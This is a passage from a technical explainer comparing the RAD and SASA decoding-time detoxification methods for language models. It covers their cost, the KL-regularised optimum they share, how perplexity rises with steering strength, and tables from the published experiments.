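| RAD, no caching | 5.5 | 4.3 GB | 5.6 | 16.7 GB |

SASA added 38 per cent to the running time with GPT-2 Large and 7 per cent with Llama-2-7B, far less than RAD did. SASA used less memory than RAD with GPT-2 Large but more with Llama-2-7B. Ko and colleagues caution that neither method was optimised and that establishing the limits of each would take more careful engineering.

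SASA runs the full base model on every candidate, so with ten candidates it needs about ten times as many arithmetic operations as unsteered generation. RAD with caching needs far fewer than SASA, even for 20 candidates, because its reward model is small.

SASA's short running times are still plausible. A graphics processor that generates one text at a time usually spends more time loading the model's weights than doing arithmetic, and it can load them once for all ten candidates. A server that generates many texts at once has less spare capacity for arithmetic, so SASA could well be slower than a cached RAD there.

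The code that IBM later published does cache the representations of the text so far, and computes only the new token for each candidate. After sampling a token, it keeps that candidate's embedding and logits for the next step, so the base model doesn't have to process the token again. However, it copies the cached representations for each candidate, so memory use grows with the number of candidates.

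Ko and colleagues mention a variant that would use less computation by intervening only once every few tokens. In the extreme case, the program would rate the text only at its last token, which would help only if it had kept several continuations and could choose the least toxic one.

Steering for a second attribute should take little extra computation. The program has already computed the candidates' embeddings, so another attribute needs only its own w and one more multiplication per candidate. Ko made this point to MIT and named truthfulness and helpfulness as possible additions, but the SASA paper leaves combinations of attributes to future work. The paper does include a version of the classifier for preference data, in which annotators have marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. In that version, w comes from the average difference between the embeddings of the better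 and worse responses.

### Dependence on the base model's embeddings

SASA needs fewer labelled comments than Ko and colleagues used. The classifier's accuracy stopped improving at around 500,000 comments, a quarter of the dataset. IBM's tutorial uses just 100 comments with the smallest GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 numbers. The embeddings of 100 comments vary in at most 98 independent directions, and the code has to discard the rest. That many comments are enough to demonstrate the software, but probably not to find a reliable boundary.

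More comments can't compensate for a model whose embeddings don't separate toxic text from non-toxic text. Ko and colleagues list this as SASA's main limitation and expect it to affect smaller models most. As evidence, they note that SASA trails RAD by more with GPT-2 Large than with Llama-2-7B. But the tokenizer mismatch may have made RAD worse on Llama-2-7B, which would also narrow the gap.

On the challenging prompts, SASA at β = 100 reduced average maximum toxicity by 61 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and by 39 per cent for Llama-2-7B, which has had no such training. Ko and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes a model's embeddings more informative about toxicity.

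RAD offers a partial check on this explanation because it doesn't use the base model's embeddings. At β = 300, it reduced toxicity by 44 per cent with the instruction-tuned model and 37 per cent with Llama-2-7B. Some of SASA's improvement with the instruction-tuned model therefore probably comes from better candidates, which would help any method. But RAD's gain of 7 percentage points is much smaller than SASA's 22, as one would expect if the embeddings had improved too.

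## Why does lower toxicity raise perplexity?

Perplexity rises when steering moves probability from toxic tokens with high probability to harmless tokens with lower probability. As steering gets stronger, each further reduction in toxicity also raises perplexity more. Both effects follow from the formula that RAD and SASA share.

### The shared formula as an optimum

Let πᵢ be the base model's probability for candidate i after truncation, and let rᵢ be the candidate's score, which is the reward in RAD and the share of the bonus in SASA. Steering replaces π with a new distribution p. The KL divergence between them is

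KL(p‖π) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / πᵢ)

It is zero when p equals π and positive otherwise. Ko and colleagues looked for the p that maximises

Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − KL(p‖π) / β

The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty for departing from the base model, and a larger β makes the penalty smaller. Their Proposition 1 gives the solution:

p*ᵢ = πᵢ exp(βrᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ πⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

They prove it with a Lagrange multiplier, but substitution is quicker. Taking logarithms of the solution gives βrᵢ = ln p*ᵢ − ln πᵢ + ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

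[ln Z − KL(p‖p*)] / β

Z doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the single best choice.

Both methods add βrᵢ to the logit, which is the same as multiplying the probability by exp(βrᵢ). The proof holds wherever the scores come from, so it covers RAD's rewards as well as SASA's shares. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace the result to information theory from the 1960s and 1970s. They add that varying β produces the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, meaning that no other distribution reaches the same expected score with a smaller divergence.

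### Why the price rises

Let R be the expected score under the steered distribution. When β increases slightly, each candidate's probability changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − R). Candidates that score above the current average gain probability, and those below it lose some. The expected score therefore grows at the rate

dR/dβ = Σᵢ pᵢ(rᵢ − R)² = Var(r)

which is the variance of the scores. The KL divergence equals βR − ln Z, and the derivative of ln Z is R, so

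dKL/dβ = β Var(r)

Dividing the second rate by the first gives dKL/dR = β, so a small increase in expected reward raises the KL divergence by β times as much. Raising the expected reward at a step by 0.01 adds about 0.1 nats of KL divergence at β = 10 and about 1 nat at β = 100. While β is small and the variance has hardly changed, the total KL divergence grows with the square of the gain in expected reward.

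The three candidates from the RAD example show the effect. The last column is the increase in KL divergence from the previous row divided by the increase in reward.

| β | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | KL per unit of added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.485 | 0 | |
| 5 | 0.886 | 0.74 | 1.8 |
| 22 | 0.925 | 1.06 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 0.940 | 1.59 | 35 |

Once the harmful token has almost disappeared, the variance is close to zero and only expensive gains remain.

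β multiplies each method's own score, so using the same β in RAD and SASA doesn't imply the same increase in perplexity for a given reduction in toxicity.

### From KL divergence to perplexity

Experiments on detoxification usually report perplexity, which is related to KL divergence but can move differently. The expected surprise of a steered choice under the base model is

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln πᵢ = KL(p‖π) + H(p)

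where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the steered distribution, a measure of how uncertain the choice is. Without steering, the KL divergence is zero and the expected surprise is just the base model's entropy. Steering usually makes choices more certain, which lowers the entropy. Surprise therefore increases only if the added KL divergence is larger than the lost entropy.

In the RAD example at β = 50, the KL divergence is 1.59 nats and the entropy falls by 0.40 nats, from 0.90 to 0.50. Because the KL divergence is larger than the fall in entropy, the perplexity of the step rises from 2.5 to 8.0.

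Perplexity can fall instead if the most likely token is also the least toxic. With the same base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, setting β = 5 gives a KL divergence of 0.10 and lowers entropy by 0.29, so the perplexity of the step drops from 2.5 to 2.0. Expected surprise changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance between a candidate's score and its surprise. Steering therefore raises perplexity when high-scoring candidates tend to be unlikely, and lowers it when they tend to be likely.

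Ko and colleagues recorded one such fall in perplexity with GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts. Raising RAD's β from 10 to 50 reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.822 to 0.681 and perplexity from 7.69 to 7.32. Perplexity then rose to 7.55 at β = 100. A loss of entropy could explain the dip, but so could a few very unusual continuations at β = 10. At all three values of β, perplexity was higher than the 6.88 measured for unsteered text.

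The difference between KL divergence and perplexity also limits what Proposition 1 proves about the experiments, because a distribution that is optimal for one is generally not optimal for the other. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino study a broader formula, p proportional to π^α exp(βr), in which α = 1 corresponds to RAD and SASA and an α above 1 sharpens the base model's distribution. In the original three-candidate example, α = 2 and β = 7 give an average reward of 0.889 and a perplexity of 3.8, compared with 0.886 and 4.4 for α = 1 and β = 5. The sharpened version looks better on both measures, although its KL divergence is larger (0.83 against 0.74).

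Sharpening does this by reducing variety. If the only aim were to minimize expected surprise for a given expected score, the best distribution would need at most two candidates at each step.

### The score is taken as given

Proposition 1 shows how to increase a score efficiently. It would hold even if the score were unrelated to toxicity, so it provides no evidence that the score measures toxicity.

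The proof also doesn't justify SASA's use of softmax to turn margins into shares. Ko and colleagues call the first term of their objective the "expected margin", but the term is actually the expected share. Maximising the expected margin itself would mean adding β times the raw margin to each logit, and the same proof would show that this is optimal too.

The optimum also applies only to the candidates that survive truncation, and only to the choice of a single token.

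### One token or the whole continuation

Users care about the finished text, so a more natural objective would score complete continuations. By the same proof, the best distribution over complete continuations y is proportional to π(y) exp(βr(y)). Sampling from it one token at a time requires accounting for every continuation that could follow each candidate token.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that the exact rule is to multiply a candidate's base probability by the average of exp(βr(y)) over all the ways the base model might finish the text. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use a simpler multiplier, exp(βV), where V is the average of r(y) over the same endings. They prove that this multiplier is optimal when the objective combines the eventual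 reward with the KL divergence of the next token alone, and they describe that objective as more restrictive than one for whole responses.

RAD's reward model also estimates an average over endings, but it learns from endings that Jigsaw commenters wrote. Mudgal and colleagues instead train their scorer to predict how the base model's own text will turn out, so RAD's estimate is less suitable where the base model writes differently from the commenters.

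Averaging rewards before exponentiating them can favor a different candidate than exponentiating first. Suppose candidate X leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while candidate Y always leads to 0.6. At β = 10, Controlled Decoding, which averages first, multiplies the odds of X over Y by exp(10 × (0.5 − 0.6)), or about 0.37, whereas the whole-sequence rule, which exponentiates first, multiplies them by about 27.

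The two rules rest on different assumptions about how the remaining tokens are chosen. The plain average is the right forecast if the base model finishes the text without steering. The whole-sequence rule accounts for continued steering, which can avoid most of X's bad endings. As β grows, its forecast approaches the reward of the best possible ending, which is the target of the FaRMA reward model. This higher forecast is justified only if there are harmless candidates at later steps and the score identifies them.

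Computing the whole-sequence rule exactly is impractical, because 20 candidates at each of 20 steps give about 10²⁶ possible continuations. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, consider using a reward model trained on prefixes instead. They prove that the resulting next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two optimal policies, one for texts of the current length and one for texts one token shorter. Each policy is optimal for its own length, but the continuation as a whole does not follow a single optimal policy. They accept this in exchange for a method that runs in reasonable time.

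Their paper also criticises reward models trained only on complete texts, and at one point wrongly includes RAD among them. The criticism fits SASA better, but the paper's proof concerns reward models trained on pairs of responses and doesn't show that SASA's margins are arbitrary. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method that addresses the problem, GenARM (2025), whose reward model directly guides the generation of individual tokens.

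The reward lost by steering token by token seems to depend on the task. Rashid and colleagues compared their prefix-trained, token-level method with generating ten complete responses and keeping the best. On summaries of Reddit posts, their method averaged a reward of 2.36, compared with 2.2 for best-of-ten. On dialogue, it averaged −0.88, compared with 0.17 for best-of-ten. Each average comes from only 100 samples, and neither task was detoxification.

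Two compromises use more computation to get closer to whole-sequence steering. Zhao and colleagues keep several unfinished texts at once, copy the promising ones and discard the others. They then weight the survivors by the score of the finished text, which corrects for errors in the earlier forecasts. Mudgal and colleagues propose sampling several short blocks from the base model and keeping the block with the best score. This method matched the reward of choosing among complete responses while using up to ten times fewer samples. Because the unmodified base model generates each block, the method should also help preserve fluency.

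### Over-optimising the score

Let tᵢ be the harmlessness rating an ideal judge would give candidate i. As β increases, the expected value of t changes at a rate equal to the covariance between t and the score r. If the score were perfect, this covariance would equal the variance of t, which is never negative. With an imperfect score, the covariance can shrink to zero or become negative while the KL divergence continues to rise.

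In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this covariance to find the point at which further optimisation does harm. They distinguish four patterns, in which true quality improves throughout, improves and then declines, declines and then improves, or declines from the start. Reward hacking usually means the second pattern. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The candidate with the highest score is often one that the reward model has scored too highly.

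One test of this idea used small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, whose scores counted as the true reward. The small models' scores were then used to select from up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of responses to choose from increased. In a separate simulation, the score was wrong only for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses. Even so, once there were around 50 responses to choose from, a well-chosen rule that favoured high-scoring responses without always taking the top one achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the top one.

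These experiments selected whole responses, but the same problem can arise at each step of RAD. At low β, most of the improvement comes from large differences between toxic and harmless candidates, which the reward model is likely to get right. At high β, the remaining differences may be smaller than the reward model's error. The score's covariance with true harmlessness is then probably small, and raising the score further increases perplexity the most.

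In the tests by Ko and colleagues, average maximum toxicity fell with every increase in β up to 500, for both methods and on every set of prompts. The Perspective API scored those texts, so the steering signals remained useful for lowering Perspective scores. The results can't rule out errors that Perspective shares with the signals, or a decline in qualities that neither Perspective nor the signals measure.

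*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that earlier analyses of reward and KL divergence offer no guarantee when the reward model differs from the true reward. Proposition 1 has the same limitation. KL divergence still serves as a rough warning of overfitting. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 nats per response, because models show clear signs of overfitting beyond that. Divergence adds up across steps, so that limit would allow an average of 0.5 nats per step in a 20-token continuation.

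One proposed safeguard, from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, is to limit the range of the reward, which limits how far steering can move the model. RAD's rewards and SASA's shares already lie between 0 and 1, but multiplying them by a β of 50 makes that limit very loose. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino instead use a small set of examples with known true rewards to choose the weights on the base model and the reward model, which they tested on visual questions and mathematics. RAD and SASA have no such step, and the user chooses β.

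Truncation also provides some protection. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) restricts steering to plausible tokens, because its signal may be unreliable for improbable ones and maximising it without restriction typically produces degenerate text. But truncation can remove the only harmless tokens.

### Toxic prompts and missing alternatives

Even with a perfect toxicity score, excluding toxic candidates changes the base model's distribution. Suppose the harmless candidates have a total base probability of h. Removing all the toxic ones and rescaling the rest gives the smallest possible KL divergence from the base distribution, −ln h. This is 0.11 nats if the harmless candidates have 90 per cent of the probability, and 2.3 nats if they have 10 per cent.

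A moderate β may leave a toxic tendency largely intact. Wang, Lin and colleagues give a similar example in which a model produces a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. A reward difference of 1, at a strength of 1, changes these probabilities only to 0.77 and 0.23. The product of strength and reward difference must reach 6.8 to raise the neutral answer to 99 per cent, but only 2.4 if that answer starts at 90 per cent. If the reward gap between toxic and harmless candidates is 0.7, as in the RAD example, these products correspond to β values of about 10 and 3.

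The same minimum applies to complete continuations, where it is low. If half of the base model's continuations of a prompt are toxic, excluding them requires a KL divergence from the base model of at least 0.69 nats in total, or 0.035 nats per token over 20 tokens. If 90 per cent are toxic, the minimum is about 0.12 nats per token. If entropy did not change, these minimums would raise perplexity by 3.5 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second.

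The measured increases are larger. On the challenging prompts, SASA at β = 500 raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.28 to 7.20 (about 0.31 nats per token), and 45 per cent of prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. Part of the difference may be unavoidable, because harmless replies to a hostile opening could be more varied, and so less predictable, than abusive ones. The rest presumably comes from imperfect scores and steering one token at a time. The published figures don't separate these causes.

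Sometimes the candidate set contains no harmless token. Under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only candidate, so steering can't change the outcome. This can happen when a prompt stops in the middle of an obscene phrase. In one example from Ko and colleagues, the prompt breaks off after the first letter of an obscene football chant, and SASA completed the word at both β = 10 and β = 500. Avoiding the word would have required changing an earlier token, which the prompt had already fixed.

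A larger candidate set might include a harmless alternative, but choosing it could raise perplexity. If harmless tokens have only 2 per cent of the probability, choosing one adds at least 3.9 nats to the text's negative log-likelihood. Averaged over 20 tokens, this would raise perplexity by about 22 per cent if the rest of the text were equally predictable.

Ko and colleagues also combined SASA with a ban on 403 words, using Llama-2-7B and the challenging prompts. At β = 500, the ban reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.20 to 19.66. The ban applies even when the alternatives are very unlikely. With steering alone, a toxic token remains more likely than a harmless one if its logit exceeds the harmless token's by more than β times the difference between their scores.

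## How much perplexity does RAD pay at each strength?

RAD lowers GPT-2 Large's toxicity with little increase in perplexity up to about β = 100. Beyond that, each further reduction in toxicity comes with a much larger increase in perplexity. The figures come from tests that Deng and Raffel published in 2023. They steered the model on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts at seven values of β and with two candidate set sizes, and scored the output with the Perspective API in May and June 2023.

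### Results with GPT-2 Large

The table shows the results for k = 20. The last column gives the rise in perplexity for each 0.01 fall in average maximum toxicity, compared with the previous row.

| β | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Dist-2 | Added perplexity per 0.01 cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 | 0.85 | |
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 | 0.81 | |
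| 20 | 0.232 | 0.042 | 12.57 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.211 | 0.026 | 12.69 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 15.93 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 | 0.76 | 2.7 |

Between β = 10 and β = 100, each 0.01 cut in RAD's toxicity adds about 0.1 points of perplexity on average. Between β = 100 and β = 300, it adds about 1.3 points. In proportional terms, the first increase in β lowers toxicity by 44 per cent and raises perplexity by 9 per cent, while the second lowers toxicity by 33 per cent and raises perplexity by 46 per cent.

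Measured by toxic rate, the last reductions look even smaller relative to the perplexity they add. Raising β from 10 to 100 reduces the number of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from about 760 to about 50. Raising it to 300 removes only about 40 more, because so few are left. For most purposes, β = 100 would be a sensible maximum.

The table doesn't show how much steering at β = 10 changes perplexity from the unsteered baseline, because the two rows used different sampling methods. The unsteered perplexity of 11.31 comes from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, whereas RAD used top-k. A run with k = 20 and β = 0 would separate the effect of steering from that of the sampling method, but the RAD paper doesn't include one.

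Steering probably accounts for little of the 1.23-point difference, since doubling β from 10 to 20 adds only 0.03. Later tests by Troshin and colleagues also suggest this, because their three reward models lowered toxicity by different amounts at β = 10 but gave almost the same perplexity.

### Why the price climbs so fast

In theory, each further reduction in toxicity should raise perplexity more as β grows, but the table shows a steeper increase than the theory predicts. At a single step, the KL divergence added per unit of expected reward equals β. Raising β from 200 to 300 should therefore add about ten times as much KL divergence per unit of reward as raising it from 20 to 30. In the table, it adds 47 times as much perplexity per 0.01 reduction in toxicity, or about 33 times as much when perplexity is converted to nats.

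Two things could explain the gap. At low β, the loss of entropy offsets much of the added KL divergence, which keeps perplexity down. At high β, a higher reward may no longer lower the Perspective score as much, because the reward model is ranking texts that Perspective rates as about equally harmless.

If the base model gives one candidate word 100 times the probability of another, RAD makes them equally likely only when the less likely word's reward is higher by ln(100)/β. This gap is 0.46 at β = 10, 0.046 at β = 100 and 0.015 at β = 300. At β = 10, only a contrast like the one between an insult and an ordinary word is large enough. At β = 300, the reward model's errors alone could easily create a large enough gap between two ordinary words, so RAD will often pick a strange word over a natural one with no real reduction in toxicity.

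### The effect of k

Deng and Raffel repeated the test with the 50 most probable tokens as candidates instead of 20. The last column compares perplexity with the k = 20 result at the same β.

| β | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Dist-2 | Perplexity relative to k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.267 | 0.069 | 16.86 | 0.84 | +34% |
| 100 | 0.146 | 0.004 | 18.97 | 0.84 | +38% |
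| 200 | 0.112 | 0.001 | 23.63 | 0.83 | +48% |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 32.84 | 0.79 | +64% |

At low strength, k, the number of candidates, affects perplexity much more than β does. With β at 10, raising k from 20 to 50 increases perplexity from 12.54 to 16.86 and leaves toxicity almost unchanged. With k at 20, β would have to rise to about 220 to reach the same perplexity, and by interpolation toxicity would then be about 0.11 instead of 0.267.

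The gap between the two settings widens as β rises. With weak steering, the tokens ranked 21st to 50th remain about as unlikely, relative to the others, as they were in the base model. With strong steering, RAD can select one of these improbable tokens for a slightly higher reward, and a larger candidate set contains more of them.

Deng and Raffel write that a larger k improves diversity and slightly reduces toxicity. Diversity does improve, but average maximum toxicity differs by at most 0.002 between k = 20 and k = 50, and it is slightly higher with k = 50 at the two lowest strengths. The toxic rate better supports their claim about toxicity, since it is lower with k = 50 at six of the seven strengths and equal at the seventh. Perhaps the 20 most likely tokens occasionally all lead towards abuse, and a longer list includes a safer option. That would help too few prompts to change the average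 much.

### Diversity

A larger k raises both perplexity and diversity, in line with what Holtzman and colleagues found. A larger β raises perplexity but lowers diversity. At k = 20, Dist-2 falls from 0.81 to 0.76 when β rises from 100 to 300.

RAD follows Liu and colleagues in measuring diversity by counting distinct word pairs across all 25 continuations of a prompt. The diversity score therefore falls when the continuations resemble one another, as well as when one of them repeats itself. Strong steering makes the continuations more alike, and if it favours candidates to which the base model assigns low probability, it also raises perplexity.

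Deng and Raffel conclude that RAD lowers toxicity without much loss of diversity. Their figures support this up to β = 100. With k = 20, Dist-2 is 0.81 at every strength from 10 to 100, so the drop from the unsteered 0.85 probably comes from restricting the choice to 20 tokens rather than from steering. With k = 50, it is 0.84 over the same range. At β = 300, Dist-2 is 0.05 lower than at β = 100 for both values of k, so the conclusion understates the loss of diversity at that strength.

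### RAD and the older methods

RAD did better than every other decoding-time method in the 2023 comparison. The closest was Rectification, which lowers the probability of tokens likely to lead to a toxic ending. Rectification had an average maximum toxicity of 0.180 at a perplexity of 25.12, while RAD with k = 20 and β = 50 had 0.183 at 13.06. DExperts had 0.201 at 32.41. Different test conditions may explain some of these perplexity differences, but at other settings RAD also reached much lower toxicity than any other method in the comparison.

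Deng and Raffel also conclude that RAD matches methods that retrain the model, but this is harder to establish. Quark had a perplexity of 12.47 at a toxicity of 0.196. Interpolating between RAD's results at β = 30 and β = 50 gives a perplexity of about 12.9 at that toxicity, slightly worse than Quark's. PPO had a perplexity of 14.27 at a toxicity of 0.218, where RAD's perplexity is about 12.7, clearly better.

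The toxicity scores for Quark and PPO date from 2022. Deng and Raffel rescored the other methods but not these two, because both were trained on scores from the Perspective classifier, and training with a newer version would have produced different models. Rescoring lowered the toxicity score of unsteered GPT-2 Large from 0.527 to 0.384. It would probably have lowered the scores for Quark and PPO too, so the comparison is probably biased in RAD's favor.

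### LLaMA models from 7B to 65B

Deng and Raffel then used the same reward model to steer four LLaMA models, with k = 20 and β between 20 and 500. Each cell shows average maximum toxicity followed by perplexity. They again generated the unsteered text with nucleus sampling.

| β | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 33B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.338 / 12.93 | 0.336 / 11.81 | 0.337 / 10.80 | 0.337 / 10.42 |
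| 20 | 0.282 / 13.79 | 0.284 / 12.70 | 0.287 / 11.68 | 0.288 / 11.30 |
| 100 | 0.221 / 15.13 | 0.223 / 13.79 | 0.229 / 12.79 | 0.232 / 12.27 |
| 200 | 0.185 / 17.40 | 0.187 / 16.20 | 0.192 / 15.06 | 0.197 / 14.58 |
| 500 | 0.125 / 29.97 | 0.127 / 29.82 | 0.130 / 28.58 | 0.133 / 28.64 |

The trade-off curves have a similar shape at every size. Toxicity falls much less than with GPT-2 Large, possibly because of the tokenizer mismatch. At β = 100 it is 31 to 35 per cent lower than in the unsteered model, compared with 61 per cent lower for GPT-2 Large.

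A LLaMA model needs stronger steering than GPT-2 Large to become about as non-toxic, and its perplexity rises more. LLaMA 7B reaches a toxicity of 0.185 at β = 200, where its perplexity is 26 per cent higher than at β = 20. GPT-2 Large reaches 0.183 at β = 50, where its perplexity is 4 per cent higher than at β = 20.

Further reductions in toxicity raise perplexity sharply. At β = 500, LLaMA 65B has a toxicity of 0.133 and a perplexity of 28.64, up from 10.42 unsteered, and Dist-2 has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. Yet 1.9 per cent of prompts still lead to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 1.4 per cent for GPT-2 Large at β = 50.

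RAD reduces toxicity slightly less in larger models, though Deng and Raffel describe its performance as stable across model sizes. The four models start with almost the same toxicity, but the larger ones end up more toxic at every strength in the table. The difference in toxicity between the 7B and 65B models is about 0.01 at β = 100. Larger models may concentrate more probability on their most likely tokens, so the same addition to the logits would change fewer choices. The RAD paper doesn't test this.

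At β = 500, the four models' perplexities range from 28.6 to 30.0, a smaller relative spread than before steering. Strong steering therefore removes most of the larger models' advantage in perplexity. It multiplies perplexity by 2.7 for LLaMA 65B and by 2.3 for LLaMA 7B.

### Steering sentiment instead of toxicity

The increase in perplexity also depends on the attribute being steered. In a second experiment, Deng and Raffel trained a reward model on product and movie reviews and used it to steer GPT-2 Large toward positive continuations of negative or neutral prompts. They evaluated the results with a separate sentiment classifier.

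For sentiment control with k = 20, RAD's perplexity was 12.86 at β = 10, close to the figure for detoxification. At β = 50 it was 21.77, compared with 13.06 for detoxification. Most ordinary words are about equally harmless, so toxicity rewards often differ little between candidates and a moderate β changes few choices. Ordinary words differ more in how positive they are, so sentiment rewards have a higher variance and KL divergence grows faster as β rises.

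Negative openings are especially hard to steer towards positive text because the continuation has to go against the prompt. Without steering, none of the continuations were positive. With steering at k = 20, 20 per cent of the continuations were positive at β = 10 and 53 per cent at β = 60, where perplexity was 25.06.

More candidates helped here, unlike in detoxification. With k = 50, β = 30 was enough to make 52 per cent of the continuations positive at almost the same perplexity, 25.02. A β of 60 raised the share to 64 per cent, higher than any setting with k = 20, but perplexity rose to 39.23. The 20 likeliest tokens usually include a harmless next word, but a word that makes a negative sentence positive may well be ranked lower.

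## Which is less toxic at equal perplexity, RAD or SASA?

At equal perplexity, RAD is less toxic on ordinary prompts, and SASA is less toxic on some harder tests with Llama models. Most of the evidence comes from one paper, in which Ko and colleagues ran both methods on the same prompts with the same truncation. (Saglam and Kalogerias later tested SASA under different conditions, with a temperature of 0.1 and three continuations per prompt.)

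### Why equal β is the wrong comparison

The SASA paper lists its results by β, from 10 to 500. At the same β, SASA has lower average maximum toxicity than RAD in 27 of the 28 pairs of results on RealToxicityPrompts, BOLD and AttaQ. That count is a poor guide to which method is better, because SASA usually has higher perplexity at the same β.

On the non-toxic prompts with GPT-2 Large, for example, SASA at β = 50 has a toxicity of 0.191 and a perplexity of 10.16. RAD at β = 50 has a higher toxicity, 0.211, but a lower perplexity, 6.94. Raising RAD's β to 500 brings its perplexity to 10.05, about the same as SASA's at β = 50, and lowers its toxicity to 0.114.

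The user can set β to any number, and RAD and SASA multiply it by different quantities, so equal values of β are not comparable. Reducing toxicity with either method makes the text less predictable, which raises its perplexity. A fair comparison therefore fixes the perplexity, lets each method use whatever β it needs, and compares the toxicity.

The tested settings rarely have the same perplexity, so some figures below are interpolated linearly between two neighbouring settings. On the challenging prompts with Llama-2-7B, RAD has a toxicity of 0.550 at a perplexity of 6.86 and 0.481 at 7.33. A perplexity of 7.20 is 72 per cent of the way from 6.86 to 7.33, so the estimated toxicity is 0.550 − 0.72 × 0.069, or 0.500. If both scores change steadily with β, the true value is between 0.481 and 0.550.

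### Non-toxic prompts

Each cell gives average maximum toxicity, then perplexity.

| β | RAD, GPT-2 Large | SASA, GPT-2 Large | RAD, Llama-2-7B | SASA, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.327 / 6.62 | 0.327 / 6.62 | 0.323 / 5.14 | 0.323 / 5.14 |
| 10 | 0.271 / 6.71 | 0.278 / 7.50 | 0.289 / 5.39 | 0.286 / 5.83 |
| 50 | 0.211 / 6.94 | 0.191 / 10.16 | 0.243 / 5.46 | 0.188 / 7.01 |
| 100 | 0.184 / 7.54 | 0.152 / 11.12 | 0.217 / 5.65 | 0.146 / 7.34 |
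| 300 | 0.134 / 9.36 | 0.098 / 11.94 | 0.167 / 6.08 | 0.109 / 7.54 |
| 500 | 0.114 / 10.05 | 0.083 / 12.12 | 0.143 / 6.41 | 0.101 / 7.59 |

With GPT-2 Large, the two curves share a perplexity range of 7.50 to 10.05, and RAD is much less toxic throughout it. At 7.50, SASA's toxicity is 0.278 and RAD's is about 0.186. At 10.05, RAD's is 0.114 and SASA's is about 0.195. The last comparison hardly depends on interpolation, since SASA has a toxicity of 0.191 at a nearby perplexity of 10.16. RAD also has a lower toxic rate at 10.05, where 1.2 per cent of prompts produce at least one toxic continuation, compared with about 3.9 per cent with SASA.

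SASA needs a perplexity of about 11.7 to match RAD's toxicity of 0.114. That is 77 per cent above the unsteered model's perplexity, compared with 52 per cent for RAD.

RAD is also less toxic than SASA at equal perplexity with Llama-2-7B. At a perplexity of 6.41, RAD's toxicity is 0.143 and SASA's is about 0.238. SASA reaches 0.146 only at a perplexity of 7.34. Both methods leave slightly more toxicity in Llama-2-7B than in GPT-2 Large, although the two models start at almost the same level. At β = 500, SASA's toxic rate is 2.1 per cent with Llama-2-7B and 0.8 per cent with GPT-2 Large, and RAD's is 2.7 per cent and 1.2 per cent, respectively.

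SASA reaches lower toxicity in absolute terms (0.083 with GPT-2 Large and 0.101 with Llama-2-7B), but at perplexities that RAD never reached in these tests. Ko and colleagues describe 0.114 as the lowest toxicity RAD can reach with GPT-2 Large, but they did not try a β above 500. Deng and Raffel got RAD down to 0.099 with the same base model, using top-k sampling and an earlier version of the Perspective API. It is therefore unknown how RAD would compare with SASA at a perplexity of 12.

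Ko and colleagues also place SASA among the most fluent methods on these prompts because its perplexity stays below 20, whereas DExperts has 32.41 and GeDi 60.03. The DExperts and GeDi figures come from older experiments in which the unsteered model's perplexity was much higher than 6.62. SASA's increase over the unsteered model looks large, at 53 per cent for a toxicity of 0.191. Quark reached 0.196 with an increase of about 10 per cent in the RAD paper's comparison, and RAD reaches 0.196 here with about the same increase.

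In an appendix, Ko and colleagues concede that SASA does not always have the better trade-off curve. They say its perplexity rises slightly more than RAD's at small β on the non-toxic prompts, but the difference in their table is larger than they describe. At β = 50, SASA raises GPT-2 Large's perplexity by 53 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for RAD, and SASA's perplexity is higher than RAD's at every β up to 500.

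The measurements fit the MIT news article's summary of the results, which reports that stronger detoxification always came with lower fluency, but not its introduction, which describes SASA as detoxifying text without sacrificing fluency.

### Challenging prompts

On the challenging prompts, both unsteered models have an average maximum toxicity of almost 0.9. The cells again give average maximum toxicity, then perplexity.

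| β | RAD, GPT-2 Large | SASA, GPT-2 Large | RAD, Llama-2-7B | SASA, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
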